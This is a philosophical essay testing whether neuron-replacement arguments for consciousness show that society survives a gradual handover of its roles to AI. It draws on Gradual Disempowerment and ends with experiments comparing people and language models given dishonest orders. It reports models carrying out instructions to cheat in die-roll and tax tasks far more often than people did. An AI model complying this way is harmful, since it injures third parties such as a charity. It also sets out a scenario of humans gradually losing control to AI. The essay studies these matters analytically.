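# Why neuron-replacement arguments may fail to transfer to a handover of civilization to AI

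## The neuron-replacement argument and its conditions

A neuron-replacement argument starts from a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with artificial parts that do exactly what the neurons did. The person goes on talking and acting as before. Many philosophers hold that the person's conscious experience would also survive, and therefore that a mind need not be made of living cells. The best-known version of the argument is in David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), and critics have disputed it ever since.

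Some writers picture the future of society in a similar way. Jobs and offices, and the influence that goes with them, pass from people to AI systems a few at a time. Each system does what its human predecessor did, and civilization stays much the same. Whether the argument about brains supports this picture depends on whether a handover meets that argument's conditions, which are demanding.

### Qualia and functional organization

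Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Most people in the debate accept that qualia depend on the brain, but they disagree about which of its features matter. Some point to its biochemistry, others to quantum effects. Chalmers thinks qualia depend on the brain's functional organization, the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, and that the chemistry matters only so far as it maintains that pattern.

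His definition specifies a functional organization by the number of parts, the number of different states each part can be in, and the rules of dependence. These rules determine how each part's state depends on the previous states of all the parts and on the system's inputs, and how the system's outputs depend on the states of its parts. The definition leaves open what the parts are made of.

A network of two parts, A and B, is enough to show how this works. Each part is either on or off, a button supplies the input, a lamp is the output, and time moves in ticks. A is on if the button was down one tick earlier. B is on if, one tick earlier, the button was down and A was on. The lamp is on if B was on one tick earlier.

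| Tick | Button | A | B | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | off | off | off |
| 2 | down | on | off | off |
| 3 | up | on | on | off |
| 4 | down | off | off | on |
| 5 | up | on | off | off |

The lamp lights once, at tick 4, because someone held the button down for two consecutive ticks. An engineer could build A and B from relays or transistors, or use two clerks with flags instead. The functional organization is the same as long as the rules hold.

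B's local function is its output for every input it could receive. This fits in a table of four rows, one for each combination of A and the button, and B comes on in only one of them. Suppose the engineer replaces B with a cheaper part that copies A. The copier matches B in three of the four rows. In the fourth, where A is on and the button has just come up, B would go off but the copier comes on. Someone who tested the copier only by holding the button down throughout, or by never touching it, would find no fault. But its local function is different from B's, and sooner or later the lamp will light when it shouldn't.

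The network also shows why the grain of a description matters, meaning how finely it divides a system into parts and states. A single part with three states could run the lamp just as well by counting how many ticks the button has been down, stopping at two. The two machines would behave identically from the outside, but one has two parts and the other has one. Chalmers sets the grain fine enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough for the brain, though a coarser level might also work.

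Two systems with the same organization can also be in different states. Two copies of the network, one with A on and the other with A off, follow the same rules but will respond differently to the next press. Chalmers gives the example of a sleeping twin, who might share his organization but certainly does not share his experiences. He therefore calls two systems functional isomorphs only when they share an organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states at the time. An isomorphic replacement is one that leaves the organization of the whole unchanged. His principle of organizational invariance holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has the same kind of experience as the original.

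He offers this as a claim about the laws of nature in the actual world, and does not argue that an unconscious isomorph would be a contradiction. He does not claim to prove the principle, but uses the thought experiments to show that denying it is harder to defend than its opponents had expected.

### Where the scenario came from

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described neuron replacement before Chalmers did, in a 1980 reply to the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing more and more of a person's brain cells, each with the same input and output as the cell it replaced. He objected that, if Searle was right, the person would keep speaking exactly as before but would at some point stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn thought this astonishing enough to count against Searle's view.

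Cuda (1985) had the same opponent in mind, or at least anyone who, like Searle, takes the mind to be physical but denies that a brain simulator made of water pipes has one. In his thought experiment, a patient named Fred loses his neurons over a series of operations, and tiny people with devices that can read and set a neuron's state stand in for the missing cells. The roboticist Hans Moravec had a more practical aim in *Mind Children* (1988), where a robot surgeon moves a patient into a computer by simulating the brain layer by layer. The patient is awake and presses a button to compare the simulation with the tissue. Searle took up the scenario in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) and imagined it going badly for the patient. Chalmers added a close look at the people in the middle of the series.

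### Fading Qualia

Chalmers starts by assuming that his opponents are right. Suppose a silicon system, Robot, is a functional isomorph of a man at a basketball game, whom Chalmers calls "me" and Mogensen, a later critic, calls Dave. Dave sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd shouting and has a throbbing headache. Robot takes in the same scene and makes the same remarks but feels nothing, because it is made of silicon.

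The argument then fills in the cases between them. In the first, a surgeon replaces one of Dave's neurons with a chip that has the same local function. Tiny converters turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones for the chip, and others turn its output back into signals the neighbouring neurons can use. In the next case, the surgeon replaces two neighbouring neurons and connects their chips directly, without converters between them. The silicon region grows, with converters only around its edge, until no neurons remain. If glial cells, which surround and support the neurons, play a role of their own, chips replace them too. Every system in the series has Dave's functional organization and so behaves as he does.

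The original brain has vivid experience and the fully replaced one, by assumption, has none. Experience therefore either disappears suddenly at some point during the replacement or fades gradually.

If experience disappeared suddenly during the replacement, a single neuron would be responsible for a whole field of experience, and a surgeon could switch that experience on and off by swapping the neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre, because the known laws of nature contain no such brute jumps and any particular threshold, such as half or a quarter of the neurons, would be arbitrary.

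Some writers doubt that a threshold at which experience suddenly vanishes would be so strange. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, a self-published draft, compares it to a vase hanging from a rope whose fibres are cut one by one until, at some cut, the vase falls and smashes. Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez (2024) give an equation on which the vividness of experience collapses to zero once the number of active neurons drops below a certain value. Chalmers anticipated such examples and replied that a small cause can have a large effect in these systems, but the large quantity still passes through every value in between. The vase, for example, passes through every height on its way to the floor, so experience that behaved this way would still fade, only faster. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, makes much the same point against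 the equation and adds that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think experience obeys it. Chalmers's reply assumes that experience behaves like the basic magnitudes of physics, which an opponent might not accept. Even so, the falling vase is not a close analogy for a mind that is fully conscious with one neuron more and not conscious at all with one fewer.

The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series. Where Dave sees bright red, Joe perhaps sees a tepid pink. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels his headache as the mildest twinge. But Joe is Dave's functional isomorph, so he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. If judging something is a matter of how one's brain functions, he also judges that he is seeing vivid red. He is then wrong about everything he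 is experiencing and has no way to find out, even though he reasons exactly as well as Dave.

Experience does fade in ordinary life, such as when people fall asleep, but their functioning fades with it. Drowsy people don't generally believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Anyone who thinks Joe's experience has faded has to accept that experience can fade while everything that normally accompanies it continues, and Chalmers sees little reason to think consciousness works this way. He concludes that Joe's experience is as rich as Dave's and that Robot is conscious.

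The neuron-replacement argument depends almost entirely on the premise that a rational conscious being is generally right about its own experience if it is paying attention and its mind is working properly.

### Dancing Qualia

Even if Robot must feel something, its experiences might differ from Dave's. Perhaps silicon gives a blue experience where neurons give a red one. The fading argument does not rule this out, because the systems between Dave and Robot would merely experience hues between red and blue. They could still tell as many shades apart as Dave can, their experiences would be as intense as his, and they would not be badly wrong about what they were experiencing.

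So Chalmers builds another case. He assumes that Dave's isomorph does see blue and considers the series of systems produced by replacing the brain with silicon a tenth at a time. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their makeup and yet have noticeably different experiences. Dave is one of them, and the other is called Bill. A surgeon copies Bill's silicon circuit, installs the copy in Dave's head as a backup to the matching neural circuit, and adds a switch. Both circuits can keep receiving the same signals, so their states stay in step, but only one at a time drives the rest of the brain.

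Dave looks at an apple and sees red. When someone flips the switch, he becomes just like Bill, apart from an idle clump of neurons, so he sees blue. When the switch is flipped again, he sees red. Dave is staring straight at the apple but never notices a change, because his functional organization runs exactly as it would have without the flip. Chalmers finds this much harder to accept than Joe's case. He adds that if physical details below the level of function could change what people experience, everyone's qualia might already be dancing in this way, since the molecules in a working brain change all the time.

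Chalmers sets out several limits on the switch. The switched portion need not be exactly one tenth of the brain, but it cannot be much larger. If the surgeon switched half the brain, one might reasonably say that a new person had appeared, who would have no change to notice. Twenty or twenty-five per cent might be safe. A very slight shift, from dark red to a slightly darker red, could happen in steps too small to see. Changes at the unattended edge of vision could also go unnoticed, though he thinks a world in which only those were possible would be odd. The switch cannot test whether two physically identical systems might differ in experience because of their different pasts, and it works only when the two circuits run at about the same speed.

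In his 1996 book, Chalmers set out both arguments again and rated Dancing Qualia as the stronger. Mogensen notes that Chalmers now puts more trust in Fading Qualia.

### The conditions

Chalmers nowhere sets out his requirements as a single list, but one can read them off the two arguments.

1. Each new part has the same local function as the part it replaces. It gives the same output for every input it could receive, including inputs that seldom arrive.
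2. The links between parts stay the same. A chip takes signals from the neurons, or their replacements, that fed the old cell, and passes its own signals on to the cells the old one reached. A chip with an extra connection to the far side of the brain would change the organization of the whole even if it handled its old inputs perfectly.
3. The new part is in the state corresponding to that of the old part at the time of the change.
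4. The new part runs at a speed comparable to the old one's, so that its signals arrive when its neighbours need them.
5. The system's knowledge of itself is unimpaired. It is rational, it is paying attention, and it can form accurate judgements about its own experience.

Local function, links and corresponding states together make a functional isomorph. Speed matters mainly for the switch. Self-knowledge is a premise about the patient, not a requirement on the surgeon. This premise makes Joe's mistake a problem for the argument's opponents, because the same mistake would be unremarkable in a patient who was already confused.

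The requirement about states is easy to underrate, but it is clearly separate from the requirement about rules, because two circuits that follow the same rules can be in different states. Aides has a useful example, though it is much less clear that it defeats the Dancing Qualia argument, as the draft claims. Suppose that some brain activity is random. Two circuits with identical rules will then end up in different states, and switching rapidly between them might produce a sequence of signals that neither would produce alone. Similarly, a film that alternates frames from two runs of the same random animation may look wrong even though each run looks fine. Whether the brain is random in this way is an open question.

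Searle had raised the possibility of a replacement that fails one of these tests, in which silicon implants slowly paralyse the patient. Chalmers answers in a footnote that such a case is irrelevant, because if the silicon system does not duplicate the original organization, the principle "does not even come into play". He gives the same answer to anyone who suspects that neurons do something no chip could compute. If they do, a silicon isomorph would be impossible, and facts about silicon systems would have no bearing on the principle.

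This is a good defence of the principle, but it also limits how the principle can be used. If a replacement breaks a condition, the argument supports no conclusion about the patient either way. The patient might be perfectly well, but we would need another reason to think so, because the argument allows no margin of error and gives no rule for how much is lost when a part is nearly right.

### Objections and replies

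Searle's better-known suggestion is that the patient's conscious experience shrinks as the silicon goes in, while his behaviour stays the same. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice, which he no longer controls, report a red object. Unlike Joe, who is mistaken about his experience, this patient knows the truth but cannot act on it.

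Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support that knowledge. The patient's amazement and his belief that he is going blind must correspond to some process, even if they never affect what he says. But the remaining neurons behave just as they would in a man enjoying a basketball game, and Searle would hardly attribute the panic to the silicon. The new beliefs would then have to be independent of everything happening in his head. Only a very strong dualist could accept that, and Searle is not one.

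Other critics say the series of tiny steps commits the sorites fallacy, which reasons that because removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, a single grain must be a heap too. Chalmers points out that such arguments work by ignoring the vague cases in the middle. He allows that experience might fade by degrees, then argues on separate grounds that the people in the middle would be too strange to believe in. His defence works against this objection, because he never claims that one neuron can make no difference.

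The premise about self-knowledge is more open to objection. Some patients blinded by damage to the brain's visual areas insist that they can see (Anton syndrome), so people can evidently be very wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that these patients no longer form beliefs normally, while Joe is sensible in every conversation. The philosopher Ned Block returned to this in 2023, arguing that Joe's introspection misfires completely, which sounds like a malfunction, and that calling Joe healthy because his functional organization matches Dave's assumes what Chalmers set out to prove. Mogensen finds the objection reasonable, though he would not be surprised if someone found a way to repair the argument.

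Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, object to the switch on the grounds that a change in experience need not be experienced as a change. They call the subject Bob and distinguish two complete systems. CarboBob has Bob's original visual cortex, while SiliBob has the silicon one and shares everything else. CarboBob sees a red apple, and after the switch SiliBob sees a blue one. The absurdity arises only if SiliBob experiences the apple turning from red to blue, and Chalmers gives no reason to think that he would.

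They argue that SiliBob remembers the apple as blue, not red, because recalling how something looked reruns some of the brain machinery that produced the look, and that machinery is in the cortex the switch has just replaced. As far as he can tell, the apple was always blue, so his not reporting a change is no failure of self-knowledge. They also imagine replacing the whole brain in an instant, but Chalmers had already excluded such cases by limiting the switch to a tenth of the system. The argument about memory is better and doesn't depend on that case.

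Chalmers expects that a real subject with a real switch would report a constant red throughout, and that this would be evidence for invariance that others could hardly dispute. But if van Heuveln and colleagues are right, SiliBob would give the same report whether or not the colours had changed. A subject's assurance that everything is as before is weak evidence when the operation has also replaced what the subject would use to remember how things were. Van Heuveln and colleagues take no position on whether organizational invariance is true.

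Mogensen reconsiders the middle of the fading series, supposing that consciousness is a certain pattern of activity in brain tissue, much as water is H2O. He compares the series to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one speck at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze statue of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else. On this view, Joe has the same pattern of activity in his head as Dave, but it is unclear whether it still counts as brain activity. It is therefore indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but determinate that he does not have a muffled, pink one instead. So nobody in the series is both definitely conscious and definitely wrong about their experience.

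This works most smoothly if some statements about borderline cases are neither true nor false. A rival theory of vagueness holds that there is always a sharp line, even if nobody can know where, so at some point replacing a single neuron ends a vivid experience. Mogensen argues that this is less absurd than it sounds. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over with an ever lighter pencil, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no sentence left to read.

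A difficulty arises for Mogensen if the surgeons replace all and only the neurons that carry visual information, instead of choosing neurons at random. If Joe lost visual experience but still consciously heard and felt things, he would be blind and would insist that he could see, and Chalmers's argument would regain its full force. To prevent this, Mogensen needs a kind of holism, on which the parts of a conscious state are conscious only because they belong to the whole. Chalmers accepts a form of holism, with caveats. Many who reject it do so because they think activity in the visual areas alone is enough for seeing. That view already allows for experiences a person cannot report, which counts against the premise about self-knowledge.

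So the argument has a gap, but only for people with particular views about vagueness and holism. In the working-paper version of *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) is confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but goes back and forth on the holism, and he claims only to have weakened the argument, not refuted it. He also grants every condition on the list. Each of Joe's chips has the right local function and the right links, and the dispute is over whether that is enough for consciousness.

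The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that the conditions can be met, at least by anything very unlike a neuron. The laws of nature may allow only neurons, glia and the like to do a neuron's work, and Mogensen cites Cao on the trouble a surgeon would have in getting silicon and living cells to interact properly. A chip could take over a neuron's function if that function is just to fire or not to fire, but perhaps only another neuron could if the function includes every chemical the cell releases or responds to.

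Chalmers replies that gradual replacement is surely possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary to hold that invariance is true only of those. This defends the invariance principle, which applies only if two systems are isomorphs. It does not show that a given chip, or any other particular replacement, is an isomorph of what it replaces, so anyone relying on the argument has to establish that for each part.

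## The argument applied to a whole society

People are easy to picture as the neurons of a society, but the comparison began in reverse, with philosophers imagining people as the parts of a brain.

### A nation organized like a brain

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block argues against functionalism, the view that a mental state such as pain is whatever state has the right causes and effects. He imagines a body that looks human but has a hollow head. Inside the head, nerves from the sense organs connect to a bank of lights, and a set of buttons controls the nerves that move the body. A group of little men sits inside with a notice board, where a card shows a letter that stands for the current state of the whole system. Each man follows one rule. For example, when the card shows G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together the rules specify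 how some real person would respond to any input in any state, so the body acts just as that person would.

Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, which he chose for its billion inhabitants. For one hour, each citizen carries a radio and follows one rule, while satellites display the letter to everyone. The nation now has the functional organization that the table describes. Block doubts that this makes the nation feel anything, and he thinks functionalists should give a reason to believe that it does.

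In Block's thought experiment, each citizen handles one line of a table for the whole system. The system has only one state at a time, represented by a letter that all the citizens share. A brain has billions of parts with their own states, so the nation and the brain are organized differently at the level of neurons. Some retellings change this by having the nation simulate a brain neuron by neuron.

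Chalmers answers Block that a population producing experience seems no odder than a hundred billion neurons producing it, which they do. He then reruns the fading series with tiny people instead of chips, until a whole population controls the body. He also allows people of normal size, outside the head, communicating by radio. Because the organization stays the same at every step, the problem of Joe, who is wrong about everything he feels, arises again, and Chalmers concludes that the population as a system has the original person's experiences. The people then take over one another's work, keeping written records of the state of each part they look after, until one person does all the work on paper. That person only keeps the parts interacting and would not feel the system's headache.

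By this point about a hundred billion people have given up their positions. Chalmers doesn't ask what happens to them, and doesn't need to, because he is asking what the system experiences. They are harder to leave out when the question is about a real society.

### Ramsahoye's ship

Ramsahoye's undated essay *The Ship of Theseus of the State* moves from brains to actual societies. It combines Plato's picture of the state as a ship in need of a wise pilot with the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced as they rotted until none of the original wood remained, leaving philosophers to argue about whether it was still the same ship. Ramsahoye quotes Chalmers's series of chip replacements at length and calls it the "Brain of Theseus". He sees civilization as a network of human minds that is gradually replacing those minds with AI agents, which he describes as "functionally interchangeable"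 with people and more efficient.

Societies have always replaced members who die with new ones. Ramsahoye credits class, long-lived institutions and mass culture with keeping societies stable as this happens, and he thinks the move to AI threatens that continuity. He therefore uses Chalmers's scenario without accepting its conclusion, and says the result is not the same ship. AI works faster than humans, has a larger memory and runs day and night, and he describes the ship as now travelling at "Warp Speed". He expects humans to lose control eventually because they can't steer something that moves faster than they can think. It then matters whether the AI systems in charge will look after human welfare, morality and culture.

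His two claims conflict if "interchangeable" has Chalmers's meaning, because a comparable speed is one of the conditions for a faithful replacement. Ramsahoye probably means only that an AI agent can do the same job. Block, however, argued that speed shouldn't matter. When critics said that his nation would think too slowly to hold a conversation, he imagined a race of intelligent beings so slow that we could follow them only through time-lapse films. They would still be talking to each other, and they would need slowed-down films to understand us.

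Block is right about a system whose parts all change speed together, but a handover speeds up some parts and leaves others alone. In the small network described earlier, the lamp lights only if someone holds the button down for two consecutive ticks, because A reacts one tick after the button and B needs both A and the button. Suppose an engineer replaces A with a part that does the same job but reacts at once. B now gets both inputs on the first tick, so the lamp lights after a single press. Similarly, a government might draft rules in seconds while its citizens still vote every four years. Ramsahoye's answer therefore holds up, though the trouble comes less from society's overall speed than from differences in speed between its parts.

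### The argument as three premises

Someone who wanted the reassuring conclusion that Ramsahoye rejects would need something like this:

1. AI systems can do the job that goes with every role in society.
2. If every job is still done, the society keeps its functional organization.
3. What matters about a civilization depends on its functional organization and not on what its members are made of.

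It would follow that a civilization can pass all its roles to AI systems, one at a time, and keep everything that matters about it.

This argument is a reconstruction. Few writers state it in full, but parts of it appear separately. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* collects ideas that people use to justify replacing humanity with AI. One is "Avoid substrate-chauvinism", meaning that we shouldn't discount a mind because it runs on silicon. This is close to premise 3, although someone could accept it and still think that a great deal would be lost if humans were gone. The piece criticises such ideas for often skipping hard questions, such as what would make these AI systems valuable and who has the right to decide. It is openly hostile to them and focuses more on why they spread than on whether they are true, so it is a poor guide to their best defence.

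Moravec, who devised the robot surgeon thought experiment, also called future machines our "progeny". This is a different argument from neuron replacement. Children can inherit a house without doing anything their parents did in it, so someone who thinks of AI systems as heirs doesn't need to claim that they preserve the organization of society.

### Doing the same job

The claim that AI can do every job is a forecast. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect something close to it in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complicated work, but AI could eventually compete with people at nearly all mental work, including any new work they might move into. Kulveit and colleagues are among the most worried writers on the subject, so optimists and pessimists can agree on this premise.

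However, their reasons for expecting it cause a problem for the rest of the argument. Firms will want AI systems because they decide faster, never tire and cost little to copy, all of which make them different from human employees. A chip that improved on the old neuron would fail Chalmers's conditions. A society might well be better off with improved parts, but the neuron-replacement argument doesn't support that conclusion.

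### What organization could preserve

Chalmers defends organizational invariance only for conscious experience, and he thinks most properties don't work this way. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) gives the example of digestion. A computer could go through a pattern of states that matches a stomach's, but it wouldn't digest anything. Chalmers argues that minds are an exception. Anyone who thinks that a civilization is another exception needs an argument for it.

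The Fading Qualia argument doesn't carry over to a society's self-government. It works because it is so hard to believe that Joe could be that wrong about his own experience, and a society that gradually lost its self-government would present no such puzzle. Its citizens might notice and complain. They might also fail to notice, which wouldn't be strange, because institutions can easily keep their outward forms after they stop serving their purpose. Kulveit and colleagues describe a country where people still vote and politicians still sign the laws, while AI systems advise on which laws to pass, write them and explain what they mean.

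Self-government also depends on who is governing. If all of a people's offices pass to someone else, the people no longer govern themselves, even if the new officials follow the old procedures. Culture depends partly on history, and copying a society's organization doesn't copy its history. Block gives the example of a newly made duplicate of you, identical cell for cell. The duplicate can't remember having a bar mitzvah, even if you can, because it never had one. Block concludes that functionalism can cover at most the mental states that don't depend on facts outside the person.

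Welfare raises a more basic difficulty. Nobody supposes that a neuron has interests of its own, so a surgeon who removes one owes it nothing. When an AI system takes over a person's role, the person still has needs, and a full account of how the civilization is doing has to include how that person is doing. The argument also doesn't settle whether the AI system has welfare. A system that does a clerk's work isn't a functional isomorph of the clerk's brain, so organizational invariance doesn't apply to it.

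Parts that have interests also act on those interests. Block remarks, as a curiosity, that the little men in his thought experiment might get bored and change the system to give themselves more leisure. Trade unions did roughly this when they campaigned for shorter hours.

### What the job leaves out

The remaining premise is that a society keeps its organization if every job is still done. Whether this is true depends on how finely we describe the organization. Chalmers notes that every physical system has the organization of a machine with a single state, so any two systems are organized alike if described coarsely enough. A description that lists only jobs and whether someone is doing them is more detailed than that, but still very coarse.

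Finer descriptions require much more to be matched. A system of a thousand parts with ten states each has 10^1000 possible overall states, and its rules determine what would follow from each one. The system will only ever pass through a tiny fraction of these states, but its organization also includes what it would do in the rest. This is why Block's nation can have an organization even though it exists for only an hour. A few smooth years after a handover would therefore be evidence about little beyond the situations that came up in those years.

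Someone also has to decide what counts as part of the system. Block's critics pointed out that a flood on the Yangtze would disrupt his nation in a way that nothing could disrupt a brain. He replied that whoever describes a system gets to say which signals are its inputs and outputs, and that he wasn't counting floods. This is fair enough in a thought experiment, but a similar choice to describe a company by its incoming orders and outgoing parcels leaves out most of what connects its staff to everyone else.

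Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present because of two connections between people and these systems. People steer the systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without human labour and thought, so the people in charge have to keep everyone else reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

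In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of GDP. Firms pay people, whose spending then determines what firms make. If a company replaces a warehouse clerk with an AI system that fills the same orders, its customers notice no difference. But the clerk also spent her wages on groceries, paid tax and could have gone on strike with her colleagues, and the AI system does none of this unless someone arranges it. In the terms of the neuron argument, the company has kept one of the clerk's outputs and cut several of her connections to the rest of society. One clerk makes little difference, and she may find other work. If the same thing happens in most roles, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and firms have less and less reason to produce what workers want.

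States depend on people in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues follow the scholar Charles Tilly in arguing that rulers extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed taxpayers, skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictatorship needs human police, who can refuse orders. Rentier states, which live on oil or other outside income instead of taxing their citizens, are the closest thing to a test of this argument. Their governments tend to be less answerable to the public, because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive the loss of one kind of dependence. But every rentier state so far has still needed human soldiers and officials, and a state run by AI might not.

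Culture is the most speculative of their cases. Ideas have always needed people to sustain them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could sustain such an ideology without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on close human oversight will decide more slowly than its rivals and may fail, and a government that relies on people for its defence faces the same pressure from other governments. Employing people also means meeting minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, which have few equivalents for AI systems. Once people expect a skill to be automated, they stop learning it, which makes automation more likely. Unlike Chalmers's surgeon, competition favours whatever is cheaper or more effective, and a close match to the old employee matters only if customers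 will pay for it.

The result could be a society in which every AI system does what its owner asks, yet society as a whole still drifts away from what people want. If that is possible, a society can lose its organization even when all the jobs are done. Redistribution might replace the lost wages, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income, whereas before the state depended on them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than before but have very little say. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

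### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in scenarios of this kind are far too passive. He finds that Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar account, extrapolate from the technology and treat society as a bystander. Both accounts include only feedback loops that make matters worse.

Jedlička's alternative is a set of social mechanisms that could push events in different directions. One is interpretation. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, whatever the state of its accounts. Similarly, whether AI really caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames it. Another is organized resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines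 in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have recently gone on strike over the use of AI. Many of the people now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. Institutions also differ. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI in quite different ways, so Jedlička thinks a single worldwide slide is unlikely. He even thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

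Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict. His historical examples support him less, since he concedes that the Luddites and the threshing-machine rioters often had only a short-lived effect. His point about strikes is also open to the reply that a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Much therefore depends on whether people resist early, while their work is still hard to replace. Jedlička admits that he doesn't specify when his mechanisms would be decisive, and he accepts that some paths may still end in the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear. He also allows that events might follow their account for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

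None of this helps the argument that a handover would preserve society, because resistance would change a society's organization too. A neuron carries on as before when a chip replaces its neighbour, but people respond to the replacement itself. Even if an AI system did a clerk's work perfectly, her colleagues would know she had gone, and some would look for another job or contact their union.

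## How people and language models respond to dishonest orders

The condition about local function requires a replacement to respond as the original would, even to rare inputs. For someone who works on another person's behalf, one such input is an order to cheat. Most bookkeepers receive few such orders, so a firm that replaced its bookkeepers with AI systems could run for years before anyone learned whether the AI systems handled them as the bookkeepers would have. Behavioural scientists have tested this directly by giving people and language models the same dishonest instructions.

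### The die-roll and tax experiments

In 2025, Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues reported in *Nature* on 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a die-roll task in which participants see the result of a roll, report the number and earn more money for reporting a higher one. When people reported their own rolls, 95 per cent were honest.

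The researchers then had people delegate the report to a machine, and varied how they could instruct it. Some participants specified the number to report for each possible roll, and about 75 per cent of them stayed honest. Others chose training data from an honest player, an occasional cheat or a player who always claimed a six, and only about half chose the honest player's. The rest set a dial somewhere between maximizing accuracy and maximizing profit, and only 12 to 16 per cent were honest. The dial let people profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. Agne Kajackaite, an economist who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American, in *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, that lying hurts people's self-image, and that nudging someone else towards a lie may hurt it less.

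These figures compare people who act for themselves with people who act through a machine, whereas a handover replaces a human assistant with a machine one. In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in their own words for a human agent and for a language model. Petrova (2025), in *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, reports that people did not ask the models for significantly more cheating than they asked of the human agents in the die-roll task, and asked for only slightly more in a game about tax. So there is little evidence here that people give more dishonest orders to a machine than to a human.

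People and language models differed in how they responded to the orders. The researchers recruited other participants to act as agents, offered them a bonus for doing what the writer of the instructions wanted, and gave the same instructions to language models. In the tax game, people earned income and reported it, and the tax went to charity, so cheating cost the charity money. One participant wrote the instruction, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income."

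| Instruction | Human agents who carried it out | Machine agents that carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | over 96% | over 96% |
| Cheat fully, die-roll task | 42% | 93% |
| Cheat fully, tax game | 26% | 61% |

The model in these comparisons was OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers found the same pattern with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that the models' compliance with fully dishonest instructions ranged from 58 to 98 per cent. When the instructions asked for a little cheating, the models tended to cheat more than the human agents did.

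GPT-4 is like the copy of B in the lamp network that differed from B on only one input. A firm that tested GPT-4 only on honest instructions would have found it as dependable as a person.

The percentages for people are not refusal rates for any profession, because the agents were strangers doing a small task for a small bonus, with no boss to please and no career to lose. A bookkeeper who needed her job might obey more often than they did, or less often if she feared prison. Petrova notes that the researchers say their studies leave out long-term relationships and collusion. The large difference between people and models is still informative, because both received the same instructions for the same task.

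### Judges and models on the same cases

Few officials receive an order as blunt as the one about tax. Judges more often face a case in which the law and their sense of fairness favour different sides.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges an appeal from a real war crimes case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. Precedent had no detectable effect, though law professors had predicted it would matter more than sympathy. The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention what the defendants were like. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students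 Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared the 31 judges with 91 students from elite law schools and found that the students followed the law and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran ran the same experiment on GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. They then tried to make it decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

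Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more everyday dispute, a car accident case from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, in which Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to reach a decision. The judges had to choose which state's law applied. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the state where the crash happened. South Dakota's looser standard is to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which in this case was the state where both parties lived. Klerman and Spamann also varied the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic.

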